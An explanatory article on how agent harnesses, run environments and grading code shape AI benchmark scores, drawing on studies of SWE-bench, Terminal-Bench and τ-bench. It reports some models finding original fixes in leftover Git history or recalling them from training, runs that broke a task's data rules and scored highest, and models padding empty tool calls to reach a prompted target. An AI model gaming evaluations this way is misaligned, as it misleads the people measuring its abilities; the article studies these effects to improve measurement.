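# How the evaluation harness changes what an AI model appears able to do, and how harness and model are fitted to each other

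## What is an evaluation harness, and what does it decide?

An evaluation harness is the software that runs an AI model through a test and records how it did. For a multiple-choice quiz, the software only has to send each question, collect a letter and compare it with the key. Many current tests instead require a piece of work, such as repairing a fault in a large program, which a language model cannot do by itself. Other software has to pass it the task, run the commands it writes, send back the results and end the attempt. Grading code then checks what the attempt produced. The resulting score depends on this whole arrangement, though people usually quote it as a fact about the model. Researchers disagree about how much of the score the surrounding software accounts for.

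### From model to agent

A *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. If asked to fix a bug, it can write a likely correction or a command that would run the program's tests, but it can't edit the file or run the command itself.

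The *harness*, which many researchers call a *scaffold*, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It supplies the model's prompts, or instructions, and its tools, which are operations the harness performs at the model's request, such as running a command or editing a file. It also manages the growing conversation, handles retries and applies the rules for stopping. In their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent built on a language model as a model and a harness.

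### One bug, followed through the loop

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a small example. SymPy, an open-source Python library for algebra, has a function named kernS that turns a typed formula into a mathematical expression. A user reported that kernS crashed on the formula (2\*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable, kern, before giving it a value. The task is to repair SymPy so that the formula works. A typical attempt might go as follows.

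Before the model produces any output, the harness composes the text that the model will receive. At a minimum, this text includes the bug report and instructions for requesting a command. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, builds a working harness in about sixty lines of code, with three sentences of standing instructions. OpenAI's harness, Codex, sends much more. According to Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), its first prompt contains instructions written for the particular model, a definition of every available tool, a description of which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current directory and, last, the request itself.

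Next the harness sends the text to the model, along with settings that also affect the reply. These settings control how much randomness is allowed, how long the reply can be and, for many recent models, how much reasoning the model does. Suppose the model replies with a sentence of explanation and a command that searches SymPy's files for the definition of kernS.

That command is still only text, so the harness needs a rule for extracting it from the reply. The tutorial's first version takes the first block with a particular label. If the reply contains two commands, the harness ignores the second without reporting it. If the label is wrong, the harness runs an empty command, and the model gets back an empty result with no explanation. A more robust version later in the tutorial requires exactly one block and otherwise returns an error message with an example of the correct form. The same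 reply can therefore lead to a successful search, an empty result or an error message, depending on a few lines of parsing code. Larger harnesses mostly rely on structured tool calls, where the model's provider delivers the tool's name and inputs as separate fields, which avoids much of this problem.

The harness then runs the command or blocks it. Claude Code, the harness that Anthropic builds for its Claude models, first checks a requested call against permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a rule blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach. The tutorial's harness has no such check, but it runs every command in a fresh shell, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next, and it limits each command to thirty seconds. If SymPy's full test suite takes longer than that, a model that tries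 to run it in one command won't learn whether all the tests pass.

The harness then returns the output to the model as a new message, whose form is also a design choice. The tutorial merges ordinary output and error messages into a single stream, and it switches off progress bars and the page-by-page display that would leave a command waiting for a keypress. For kernS, the error report is the valuable part of the output because it shows the line that failed. A harness that truncated long outputs might drop that line, and the model would then have to find the fault by reading the code or requesting the output again.

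After two or three rounds of this, the model writes an edit that makes the faulty line run only when kern has a value. The harness applies the edit, and another command confirms that the formula now works. Each round adds to the conversation, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Some harnesses just keep appending messages. Codex and Claude Code *compact* the history when it nears the limit, replacing older messages with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that compaction can lose specific instructions from early in the conversation, so Claude Code resends one file of standing rules with every request. A repair as small as kernS would probably finish before any compaction, but on a job with hundreds of tool calls, the summary may be the model's only record of the first hours.

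Finally, the harness decides when to stop. Codex and Claude Code end the loop when the model replies without calling a tool, while the tutorial's harness waits for an explicit exit command. A limit on turns or spending can end the attempt sooner. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a similar repair takes four turns: run the tests, read the files, edit and test again, and report. According to the documentation, a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit. If that happened to the kernS attempt, the benchmark would record the same failure as if the model had been unable to find the fault.

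Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this division of labour into symbols. Let sₜ be the full state of the attempt at step t, meaning the conversation so far and anything in storage. From it the harness builds a context, c(sₜ). The model draws its next action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on this context:

aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ))

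The outside world returns an observation oₜ, and the harness combines sₜ, aₜ and oₜ into the next state, sₜ₊₁. The model receives only the part of sₜ that the harness passes on. This supports the claim that a model cannot use information that never reaches it, however capable it is. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that recovery from errors and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness and not of the model, which seems too strong. Even when a harness delivers the error report from kernS intact, the model still has to work out which line to change, and a weaker model with the same report may change the wrong one.

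### Three things that share a name

The word "harness" had another meaning before agents became common. Around 2021 the research group EleutherAI released its LM Evaluation Harness, a program that feeds a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. *The Two Meanings of “Harness”*, a page of programmer's notes, traces the present confusion about the word to that name. OpenAI also used "evaluation harness" for the program that prepares SWE-bench's test machines and runs its tests.

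Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the two senses. An *agent harness* is the system that lets a model act by processing inputs, organising tool calls and returning results. An *evaluation harness* is the infrastructure that runs a benchmark from end to end. It hands out the tasks, runs many at once, records each step, grades the results and adds them up. Inspect, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to run its own evaluations, is an evaluation harness. "Benchmark runner" is a less confusing name for this kind of harness. The two kinds overlap somewhat, because by Anthropic's definition the benchmark runner also "provides instructions and tools", as an agent harness does.

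Hugging Face further divides the agent harness into two layers. It uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but acknowledges that for products such as Claude Code, "harness" refers to everything except the model. The narrower definition helps people who train models, but the broad one is more practical for interpreting scores, because both layers can change the result and published scores rarely separate them.

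The *grader* is the code, set of tests or judge that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. It usually runs as part of the benchmark runner. For kernS, the grader runs a test that the original programmers wrote along with their own repair, which checks that kernS applied to (2\*x)/(x-1) equals 2\*x/(x-1). This test fails on the old code and passes on a correct repair. The grader also runs older tests that already passed, to catch a repair that breaks something else. The agent sees none of these tests during its attempt, and its closing message does not affect the grade. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

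### What a score depends on

Each attempt also depends on its *run environment*, which consists of the container (an isolated copy of an operating system with the necessary software installed), its network access, the hardware and the time limits. The kernS task needs a particular old version of SymPy and a version of Python that can run it. If the container has open internet access, an agent might find the original repair online. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes such leaks, and reports that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to leave out 23 of the 500 tasks in one set of published evaluations. Two laboratories can therefore run the same benchmark with slightly different lists of tasks.

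Zhang and colleagues write the score of model M in harness H as B(M, H). With the run environment E and the grader G added, the score on a benchmark of N tasks is

S(M, H, E, G) = (1/N) × [p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N]

where each p is the probability that an attempt at that task, by this model in this harness and environment, satisfies the grader. These are probabilities because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A single pass through the benchmark gives an estimate of S, namely the share of tasks solved, or *pass rate*. Leaderboards also label it "% Resolved" or "pass@1", the 1 meaning one attempt per task. Pass@k, which credits a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds, is more lenient, and the two do not belong in the same column.

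A *configuration* is one model in one harness with one fixed set of settings. Differences between pass rates are measured in *percentage points*. If one configuration solves 200 of 500 tasks and another solves 250, their pass rates are 40% and 50%. The gap is ten percentage points, although the second configuration solves 25% more tasks than the first. On a 500-task benchmark, each percentage point equals five tasks.

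Published scores usually name M and leave out the rest, as Zhang and colleagues complain. Even the name doesn't fully specify M, because the same downloadable model can behave differently at different hosting companies. Epoch AI found some hosts that cut replies short and one where the reasoning-effort setting did not reach the model. H can also depend on M. Codex keeps separate instructions for different models, so two models tested in Codex may start from different prompts.

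### Benchmarks and harnesses in common use

SWE-bench Verified, the source of the kernS task, consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects, which human programmers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. It is still widely used, although Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, is similar but has longer tasks, many of which require changes across several files. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a complete technical job, such as building the Linux kernel from its source code or training a machine-learning model, and checks the result with tests. GAIA has little to do with programming. It asks 466 questions that take several steps of reasoning and tool use, such as searching the web or reading a file, and the grader compares a short final answer with the correct one.

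The plainest harness is mini-swe-agent. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, its only tool is the command line, and it never trims its history. The Princeton and Stanford researchers who built it also created SWE-bench. The main SWE-bench leaderboard ranks whole systems with very different designs, so the researchers compare models on a separate leaderboard, SWE-bench Bash Only, which runs every model in mini-swe-agent. Mini-swe-agent is a *neutral* harness, meaning that it wasn't built for one developer's models.

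Claude Code and Codex are *native* harnesses, which means that the same company makes the harness and the models it normally runs, and develops them together. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as the layer around the model that provides tools and manages context. It can search and edit files, run commands, browse the web and start subordinate agents that have their own conversations. Codex does similar work for OpenAI's GPT models. OpenCode and OpenHands are open-source and accept models from many developers. Docker lists OpenCode alongside Claude Code and Codex as a command-line coding harness, while OpenHands is a platform for building agents. OpenHands shortens long histories with components called condensers, and it can analyse a proposed action for safety before running it.

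## How do prompts, tools, memory and limits change a score?

Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differ in their prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. If a model scores higher in one than in the other, we can't tell from the scores alone which difference was responsible. To find out, researchers have to change one component while keeping the model, the tasks and the rest of the harness the same.

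Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broad set of such experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a small harness with parts they could swap separately, and ran four downloadable models in it: Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network) and Mistral-Medium-3.5. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 once per setting. Only the larger differences mean much, because a single run can't separate a small effect from luck, and one task on Terminal-Bench is worth 1.1 percentage points.

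### The tool interface

A model can act only through the operations that the harness offers, in the form that the harness accepts. SWE-agent, a harness that the creators of SWE-bench released in 2024, was an early demonstration that this form matters. It gave the model commands for viewing, searching and editing files that were designed for a language model. According to the summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), these commands made the agent more capable than a plain shell did.

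Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison with 2026 models. One version of their harness had only the command line, and the other also had separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. On SWE-bench Verified, the smallest Nemotron solved 25.2% of tasks with the extra tools and 10.2% without them. The largest Nemotron did better with the command line alone, solving 69.4% of tasks instead of 65.8%, and its average cost per task fell from $2.33 to $1.11. It made about a third fewer calls, probably because it packed several operations into each command.

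In the logs, the small model kept calling tools it had learned to use in training, which the command-line version of the harness didn't have. This explains much of its loss. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Mistral's result varied by benchmark. Losing the extra tools cut its score from 68.6% to 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified, where a third of its runs then ended without editing any file. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the command line, its score rose from 37.1% to 43.8%, a gain of six tasks that could be due to chance. The SWE-agent result therefore doesn't carry over to every current model. The comparison also tests more than the list of tools, because the file-editing tools came with automatic error checks that the command line lacked.

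In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) changed the interface through a single setting in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service jobs in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The setting selects one of four agent strategies included in the benchmark's software. "Tool-calling" uses structured calls, "few-shot" adds worked examples, "act" has the model write each action as text, and "react" asks for written reasoning before each action.

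On the same 15 retail tasks, GPT-4o solved ten with tool-calling (0.667) and six with react (0.400). Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from eleven to eight, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from ten to seven. The ranking also changed, with GPT-4o tying Sonnet under act but coming last under react. All three models did worst with react, even though malformed calls that end an attempt under tool-calling don't end it under react.

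These numbers are too small to show how large the effect is. When the researchers reran Sonnet with tool-calling and the same settings, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. GPT-4o's drop has a p-value of 0.29, so a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time if the two strategies were equally good. Three models did worse with react, which is better evidence against it than any one of the drops.

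Edit tools can also change the wrong text. If a function call occurs five times in a file and the model intended to replace only one, a tool that replaces every match damages the other four, and the error may go undetected. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mismatch the *intent-execution gap*. In the paper's harness, Simple Strands Agent, the model has to quote neighbouring lines to identify where each edit belongs. If the quoted text matches more than one place, the tool rejects the edit and returns the reason. After a successful edit, it lists the changed lines, so the model has less need to reopen the file and check.

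The best edit tool also depends on the model. GPT models prefer a patch format called apply_patch, while Grok 4.2 worked poorly with a combined tool for viewing and editing and better with separate ones. Nearly 44% of Grok's calls to one file-writing tool failed because the tool could only create new files inside the project folder, and Grok repeatedly used it to save temporary scripts elsewhere or overwrite existing files. Grok could recover by retrying, but each failure used up a turn. Gupta and colleagues matched or exceeded developers' published scores in 61 of 66 cases, but that result reflects their whole harness and doesn't isolate the effect of the edit rules.

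### Instructions and plans

A harness's standing instructions affect how a model divides its effort between thinking and acting. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models gathered more evidence when the prompt set a target such as fifty or more tool calls, but Gemini and Grok often sent empty tool calls until they reached the target. A general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for Gemini and Grok. A laboratory that tuned its prompt on Claude and then used it to test Gemini would have made Gemini less efficient and perhaps lowered its score.

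Fan and colleagues measured the effect of having a model write a plan before acting. Their harness included an instruction to do so, provided a tool for updating the plan, and added the current version to every later prompt. The comparison runs used the same harness without these features. For the smallest Nemotron, planning raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 13.6% to 25.2% and cut the share of runs that ended before any edit from 69% to 28%. The other three models scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower with a plan, differences that could be due to chance.

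The plan seems to have kept the small model working long enough to attempt a repair, which the stronger models did without a plan. A researcher who tested only the small model would have counted planning among the most valuable parts of the harness.

### What stays in the conversation

When an agent's conversation fills the context window, the harness can end the attempt or make room. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared both approaches. The control version of the harness sent the model the whole conversation each time and ended the run when it no longer fitted. The treatment version started shortening old tool outputs once the prompt reached half the window. It kept the four newest outputs in full and only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the permitted length each time an output's age doubled.

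The main test ran the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a context window of 20,480 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. The control version solved 43 tasks and the treatment solved 72. The treatment solved 34 tasks that the control had missed, but missed five that the control had solved. Without retuning, the treatment also raised the totals of three other models, from 22 to 53, 16 to 25 and 32 to 54.

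The advantage disappeared with a window of 262,144 tokens, which had room for everything. The control solved 102 tasks and the treatment 101. Comparing the two windows suggests that the small one made the control fail 59 tasks it would otherwise have solved, and that shortening recovered 29 of them, although Lewis ran the tests at different times, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. With the small window, the treated agents also took about twice as many turns in total as the control agents, mainly because their runs continued after the control runs had stopped.

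Lewis's treatment also sent the agent reminders when it repeated a failing command or kept rereading files, and fixed some predictable command errors. The experiment doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed to the gain, and each version attempted each task only once. Fan and colleagues isolated the effect of freeing space in the context window. In one setting, their harness changed the history only by replacing old tool outputs with short stubs. The table gives the resulting pass rates on SWE-bench Verified.

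| Model | 32k window, run ends when full | 32k window, old outputs removed | 128k window, run ends when full | 128k window, old outputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 20.6% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 43.0% | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 51.4% | 59.8% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

With the small window and no removal of old outputs, the four models score within about six points, and the largest Nemotron comes last. Most of those runs ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code, so the scores mostly reflect how quickly each model filled its window. With old outputs removed, the scores span 44 points and the Nemotrons rank in order of size. Across the four models, 79% of the runs without removal overflowed the small window and 9% overflowed the large one, and managing the history helped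 less when fewer runs overflowed.

Whether the harness made room mattered much more than how it did so. Summarising old messages, plain removal and a combination of the two all produced similar success rates, though the combination was usually cheapest. Fan and colleagues also gave the models a tool for bringing removed outputs back. In 32 paired comparisons, the version with this tool scored higher 15 times, lower 14 times and the same three times. The models hardly ever used the tool, and the scores don't show whether this was because the removed text seldom mattered or because the models didn't recognise when it did.

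Some harnesses also carry notes from one task to the next. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tests this with 376 coding tasks related to earlier ones. Success was highest when agents received a short summary of the right earlier task. When agents searched the old material freely, the gains were often small, and irrelevant material could lower the score.

### What the model can find out

A new tool can change which questions a model can answer. With web search, it can look up a fact it never learned, and with code execution, it can calculate a result it would otherwise have to estimate. A tool can also lead the model to the answer key. Fan and colleagues left web search out of their harness for this reason, since SWE-bench's tasks come from public GitHub pages.

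Gupta and colleagues measured how much one such source of answers raised scores. SWE-Bench Pro's public containers hold each project as it stood before the repair, but the Git history (the record of past changes) could still include later versions, so an agent that browsed it might find the solution. The researchers made a second set of containers with the same files but no later history. Without that history, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's from 59.9% to 56.6%, while several other models' scores barely changed. In the public containers, Opus 4.6 displayed the exact original repair and then solved the problem in 4.7% of tasks.

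The prompt affected how much this access raised scores. When the researchers told the models to inspect the Git history, Qwen3-Coder Next scored 21 points higher and Qwen3.6 27B scored 17 points higher than they did in the containers without later history. Together, the instruction and the unintended access changed these scores by more than most of the deliberate design choices in this section did.

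### Time, tokens and hardware

An attempt fails when the agent reaches a limit, such as time or memory, even if it was on the way to a solution. Terminal-Bench 2 sets its own time and memory limits for each task. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 commercial models with those limits and again without them, five times each on all 89 tasks. They report that removing the limits typically adds 5 to 10 points, though the gains for individual models ranged from under 1 point to almost 12. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 73.9% to 83.1%, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.0 rose only from 41.8% to 42.5%. GPT-5.2 was about a point behind Gemini 3 Flash with the limits and eight points ahead without them.

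Much of the gain came from a handful of tasks that agents solved reliably when they had enough time, such as building the video game *Doom* for a different type of processor. Delays unrelated to the agent's decisions also count toward the time limit. A slow connection to the model uses up time, and so does running several tasks on one machine, because they share the network while downloading the software they need.

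Anthropic measured the effect of hardware allowances separately and reported in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the most and least generous setups. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. According to ZenML, which keeps a database of case studies on running language models, the least generous setup treated each task's stated resources as both the guaranteed amount and the maximum. With no margin between the two, a brief jump in memory use, for instance while installing a package, can make the system kill the container.

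Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and chose limits that didn't affect the results, including a flat eight hours per attempt. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, but output limits still cause some failures. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded the maximum length of a reply. The maintainers hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer replies, and they say doing so might have helped.

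A token limit can even make full marks impossible. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade-style records from a deliberately unreliable service, cleans them and submits the result. One task has 750 correct records, and the model has to write all of them out in a single submission at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens. Most of the non-reasoning models had a budget of 6,000 tokens, enough for about 111 records, or 15% of the total. The grade is an F₁ score, which combines precision P (the share of submitted records that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct records that the agent submitted):

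F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

With perfect precision and a recall of 0.15, the highest possible score is about 0.26. The 12,000-token budget for reasoning models raises that maximum to about 0.46. The six models tested scored between 0 and 0.127, well below both maximums. The researchers dropped the task from their main results because it no longer measured how well the models made decisions.

### Checking and retrying

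A harness can repeat a failed operation within an attempt or restart the whole attempt. ComtradeBench shows that repeating operations within an attempt can hide how much the model itself contributes. The harness that came with the benchmark used ordinary code to repeat failed requests, fetch every page, remove duplicate records and submit the result. On the published ranking, Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

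The researchers then ran seven models on one task, which involved duplicate records, five times in each of two harnesses. The original harness did the retrying, cleaning and submitting itself, and all seven models submitted the same correct data. The second harness left those steps to the model. Four models still had perfect scores, but GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

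In the second harness, GPT-4o failed 16 of 30 runs because it didn't recover from a page-numbering mistake. It always began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1, and the error message included the same "retry" marker as a temporary fault would. In 14 runs, it eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the identical request between four and nine times, then submitted a correctly formatted result with no records and reported in a log that it couldn't fetch the data. A clearer error message might have prevented some of these failures, although other models coped with the same service.

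The benefit of retrying a whole task depends on being able to pick out the successful attempt. Gupta and colleagues report that on Deep-SWE, a benchmark of larger repairs, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by 77.7% to 74.5% with one attempt (pass@1), but GPT-5.5 leads by 85.0% to 81.9% with two (pass@2). These gaps are small enough to be noise. Pass@2 also counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeds, whereas a real harness would have to identify the successful attempt without seeing the hidden tests.

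Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested a selection method that a user could carry out. Their agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715. Keeping the best of three attempts, judged on data the agent could see, raised the score on hidden data by 0.008 over a single attempt, about three-quarters of the typical variation between identical runs. The researchers first had to reject 10 of the 312 runs for breaking the task's rules on data. Those 10 included the seven highest scores, so a harness that simply kept the highest score would have favoured runs that broke the rules.

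Extra checking within an attempt seems to bring smaller gains for strong models. When the largest Nemotron and Mistral models worked from a plan in Fan and colleagues' harness, they took almost a quarter fewer turns on SWE-bench Verified, and most of the dropped turns were checks made after an edit. Their scores fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, but neither drop is distinguishable from chance, and their costs fell by about 30%. The plan may have changed other behaviour too, so this is only indirect evidence that many of the checks were unnecessary.

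### Supplying an ability or removing an obstacle

Two harness changes can each add ten points to a score for different reasons. One change might do part of the task for the model, so that the score measures the model with help. ComtradeBench's original harness does this by assembling and submitting the final set of records. Llama 3.3 70B could fetch records, but when it had to do that step itself, it submitted an empty result. Another change might remove an obstacle that the test created. Allowing eight hours instead of a few minutes on Terminal-Bench does this, and it brings the score closer to what the model can do.

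One way to tell them apart is to relax the suspected limit and see whether the component still matters. In Lewis's tests, shortening old outputs added 29 solved tasks with a small window and none with a large one, so on those tasks it mainly made up for a window that Lewis had deliberately made small. The smallest Nemotron still needed its plan with a 128k window, which suggests that the plan made up for the model's lack of persistence. The same model's command-line failures look more like an obstacle, since many runs ended because the model called a tool by a name that the harness didn't have. A harness that translated those calls into shell commands could test that explanation.

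Some components do both. Every model has a maximum window, and on a job too long for any window, shortening the history supplies a form of memory that the model doesn't have. Whether that help is legitimate depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues express this as a condition. Let D_claimed be the set of decisions that a benchmark claims to test, and D_model the set that its harness leaves to the model. A score can count as evidence of the model's ability only if

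D_claimed ⊆ D_model

so that the model makes every decision under test. Automatic retries after a network fault are harmless in a test of algebra, but they defeat a test of recovering from faults. If the condition fails, the benchmark's designers can hand the missing decisions back to the model or describe the score as belonging to the model and harness together. Handing decisions back can create new obstacles, as it did when ComtradeBench's models had to write out 750 records on a budget that allowed for 111.

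## How does the grading code change a score?

The harness and its limits shape the work an agent hands in. The grader then marks that work as a pass or a fail, so a fault in the grader can change the score even when the work is the same.

### Three ways to mark one exam

Grading can change a model's score even on a multiple-choice exam. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the LLaMA model scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Both scores were for MMLU, an exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the programs that ran the exam.

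The original program, from UC Berkeley, compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. Stanford's program, HELM, made the model write its answer, so a model that favoured some unrelated word got no credit, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed in small ways, such as whether the word "Choices" came before the options.

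| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon by almost eight points in the original MMLU program and lost to it by four in EleutherAI's. Switching from the original to EleutherAI's version raised GPT-NeoX's score by seven points and lowered LLaMA 65B's by fifteen, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other. EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote their version to match the original, but Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers were still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts.

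### From a patch to a pass or a fail

On a coding task, the grader has to find out whether the files the agent changed work, rather than compare an answer letter. On SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, it applies the agent's *patch*, the list of lines the agent added and removed, to a copy of the project. It then adds the hidden tests, usually written by the project's original programmers, and runs them.

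The test program prints a report, and code called a parser extracts each test's name and result. The grader then checks those results against its lists of tests that should pass, which cover both the repair and older features, as in the kernS example. If any listed test fails or is missing from the report, the whole task counts as failed.

Benchmark builders usually check a grader by giving it the original repair, which should pass, and an empty patch, which should fail. This catches a broken grading setup but is little evidence that the tests are fair. Tests written alongside a repair will accept that repair, and a test can reject an empty patch without checking most of the task's requirements.

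### Wrong failures and wrong passes

A grader can fail a correct solution or pass an incorrect one. Suppose that a share *a* of a model's attempts are correct, that the grader fails correct work with probability β, and that it passes incorrect work with probability α. The model's expected score is

S = a(1 − β) + (1 − a)α

If the grader fails 10% of correct answers (β) and passes 5% of incorrect ones (α), a model that is right 90% of the time scores 81.5%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 30.5%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 51 because wrong failures lower the strong model's score more, since more of its answers are correct, and wrong passes raise the weak model's score more.

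In practice, β and α also vary between models. A model that has memorized the original repair, or happens to make the same choices as the programmers who wrote it, can pass a test that fails other correct solutions. A model that gives up early benefits most from weak tests. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a 2025 post by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, reports that the grader for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, once counted empty responses as successes.

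Researchers have found ways to estimate both errors with fairly little work. To estimate wrong passes, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 patches that had passed its tests but differed from the reference solution to the fuller test suites of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. The patches were repairs to programs that were already nearly right, so the rate could be higher for larger tasks.

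*Decided or Open?* (2026) estimates how often the grader rejects correct work from cases where the model reproduced the developer's fix exactly, which models often do. If the whole fix lies inside the section of code that the model replaced, an exact copy should pass. The estimate is the share of such copies recorded as failures, and it requires no reruns.

Whether graders more often reject correct work or accept incorrect work differs between benchmarks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tasks whose builders found 28 grader defects. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and two caused incorrect work to pass. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, *Veritas* (2026) found that graders written by AI agents mostly erred by rejecting correct work, while the benchmark's official graders mostly erred by accepting incorrect work. Some of those rejections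 were cases where the grader never returned a verdict, which the researchers counted as errors.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix the grading of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

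OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, read type hints. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so they stop with an import error if a correct solution uses a different name. Other tests covered work that the description left out. A SymPy task describes one bug in a function, but its tests check fixes for three bugs, because the original programmers had fixed them together.

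The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model struggled with them. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of all 500. If no one could solve those 82 without seeing the original repair, even a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

Some models seem to have had that advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter named edit_only that the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

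The two problems made each other worse because an over-strict test fails a model that works from the description but can pass one that remembers the answer. A higher score might therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark in training. The six-point rise that had prompted the audit amounted to 30 tasks, about the same number as the near-impossible tasks GPT-5.2 had solved. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

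The audit also affects research that assumes the benchmark is right when it fails a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked project maintainers to judge patches that had passed the tests. It assumed that they would have rejected every patch that failed, partly because engineers had screened the tests for fairness. OpenAI's findings make that assumption doubtful, so METR may have underestimated how much of the agents' work was acceptable. The findings don't undermine METR's evidence about passing patches, although maintainers can reject working code for other reasons, such as style.

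### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

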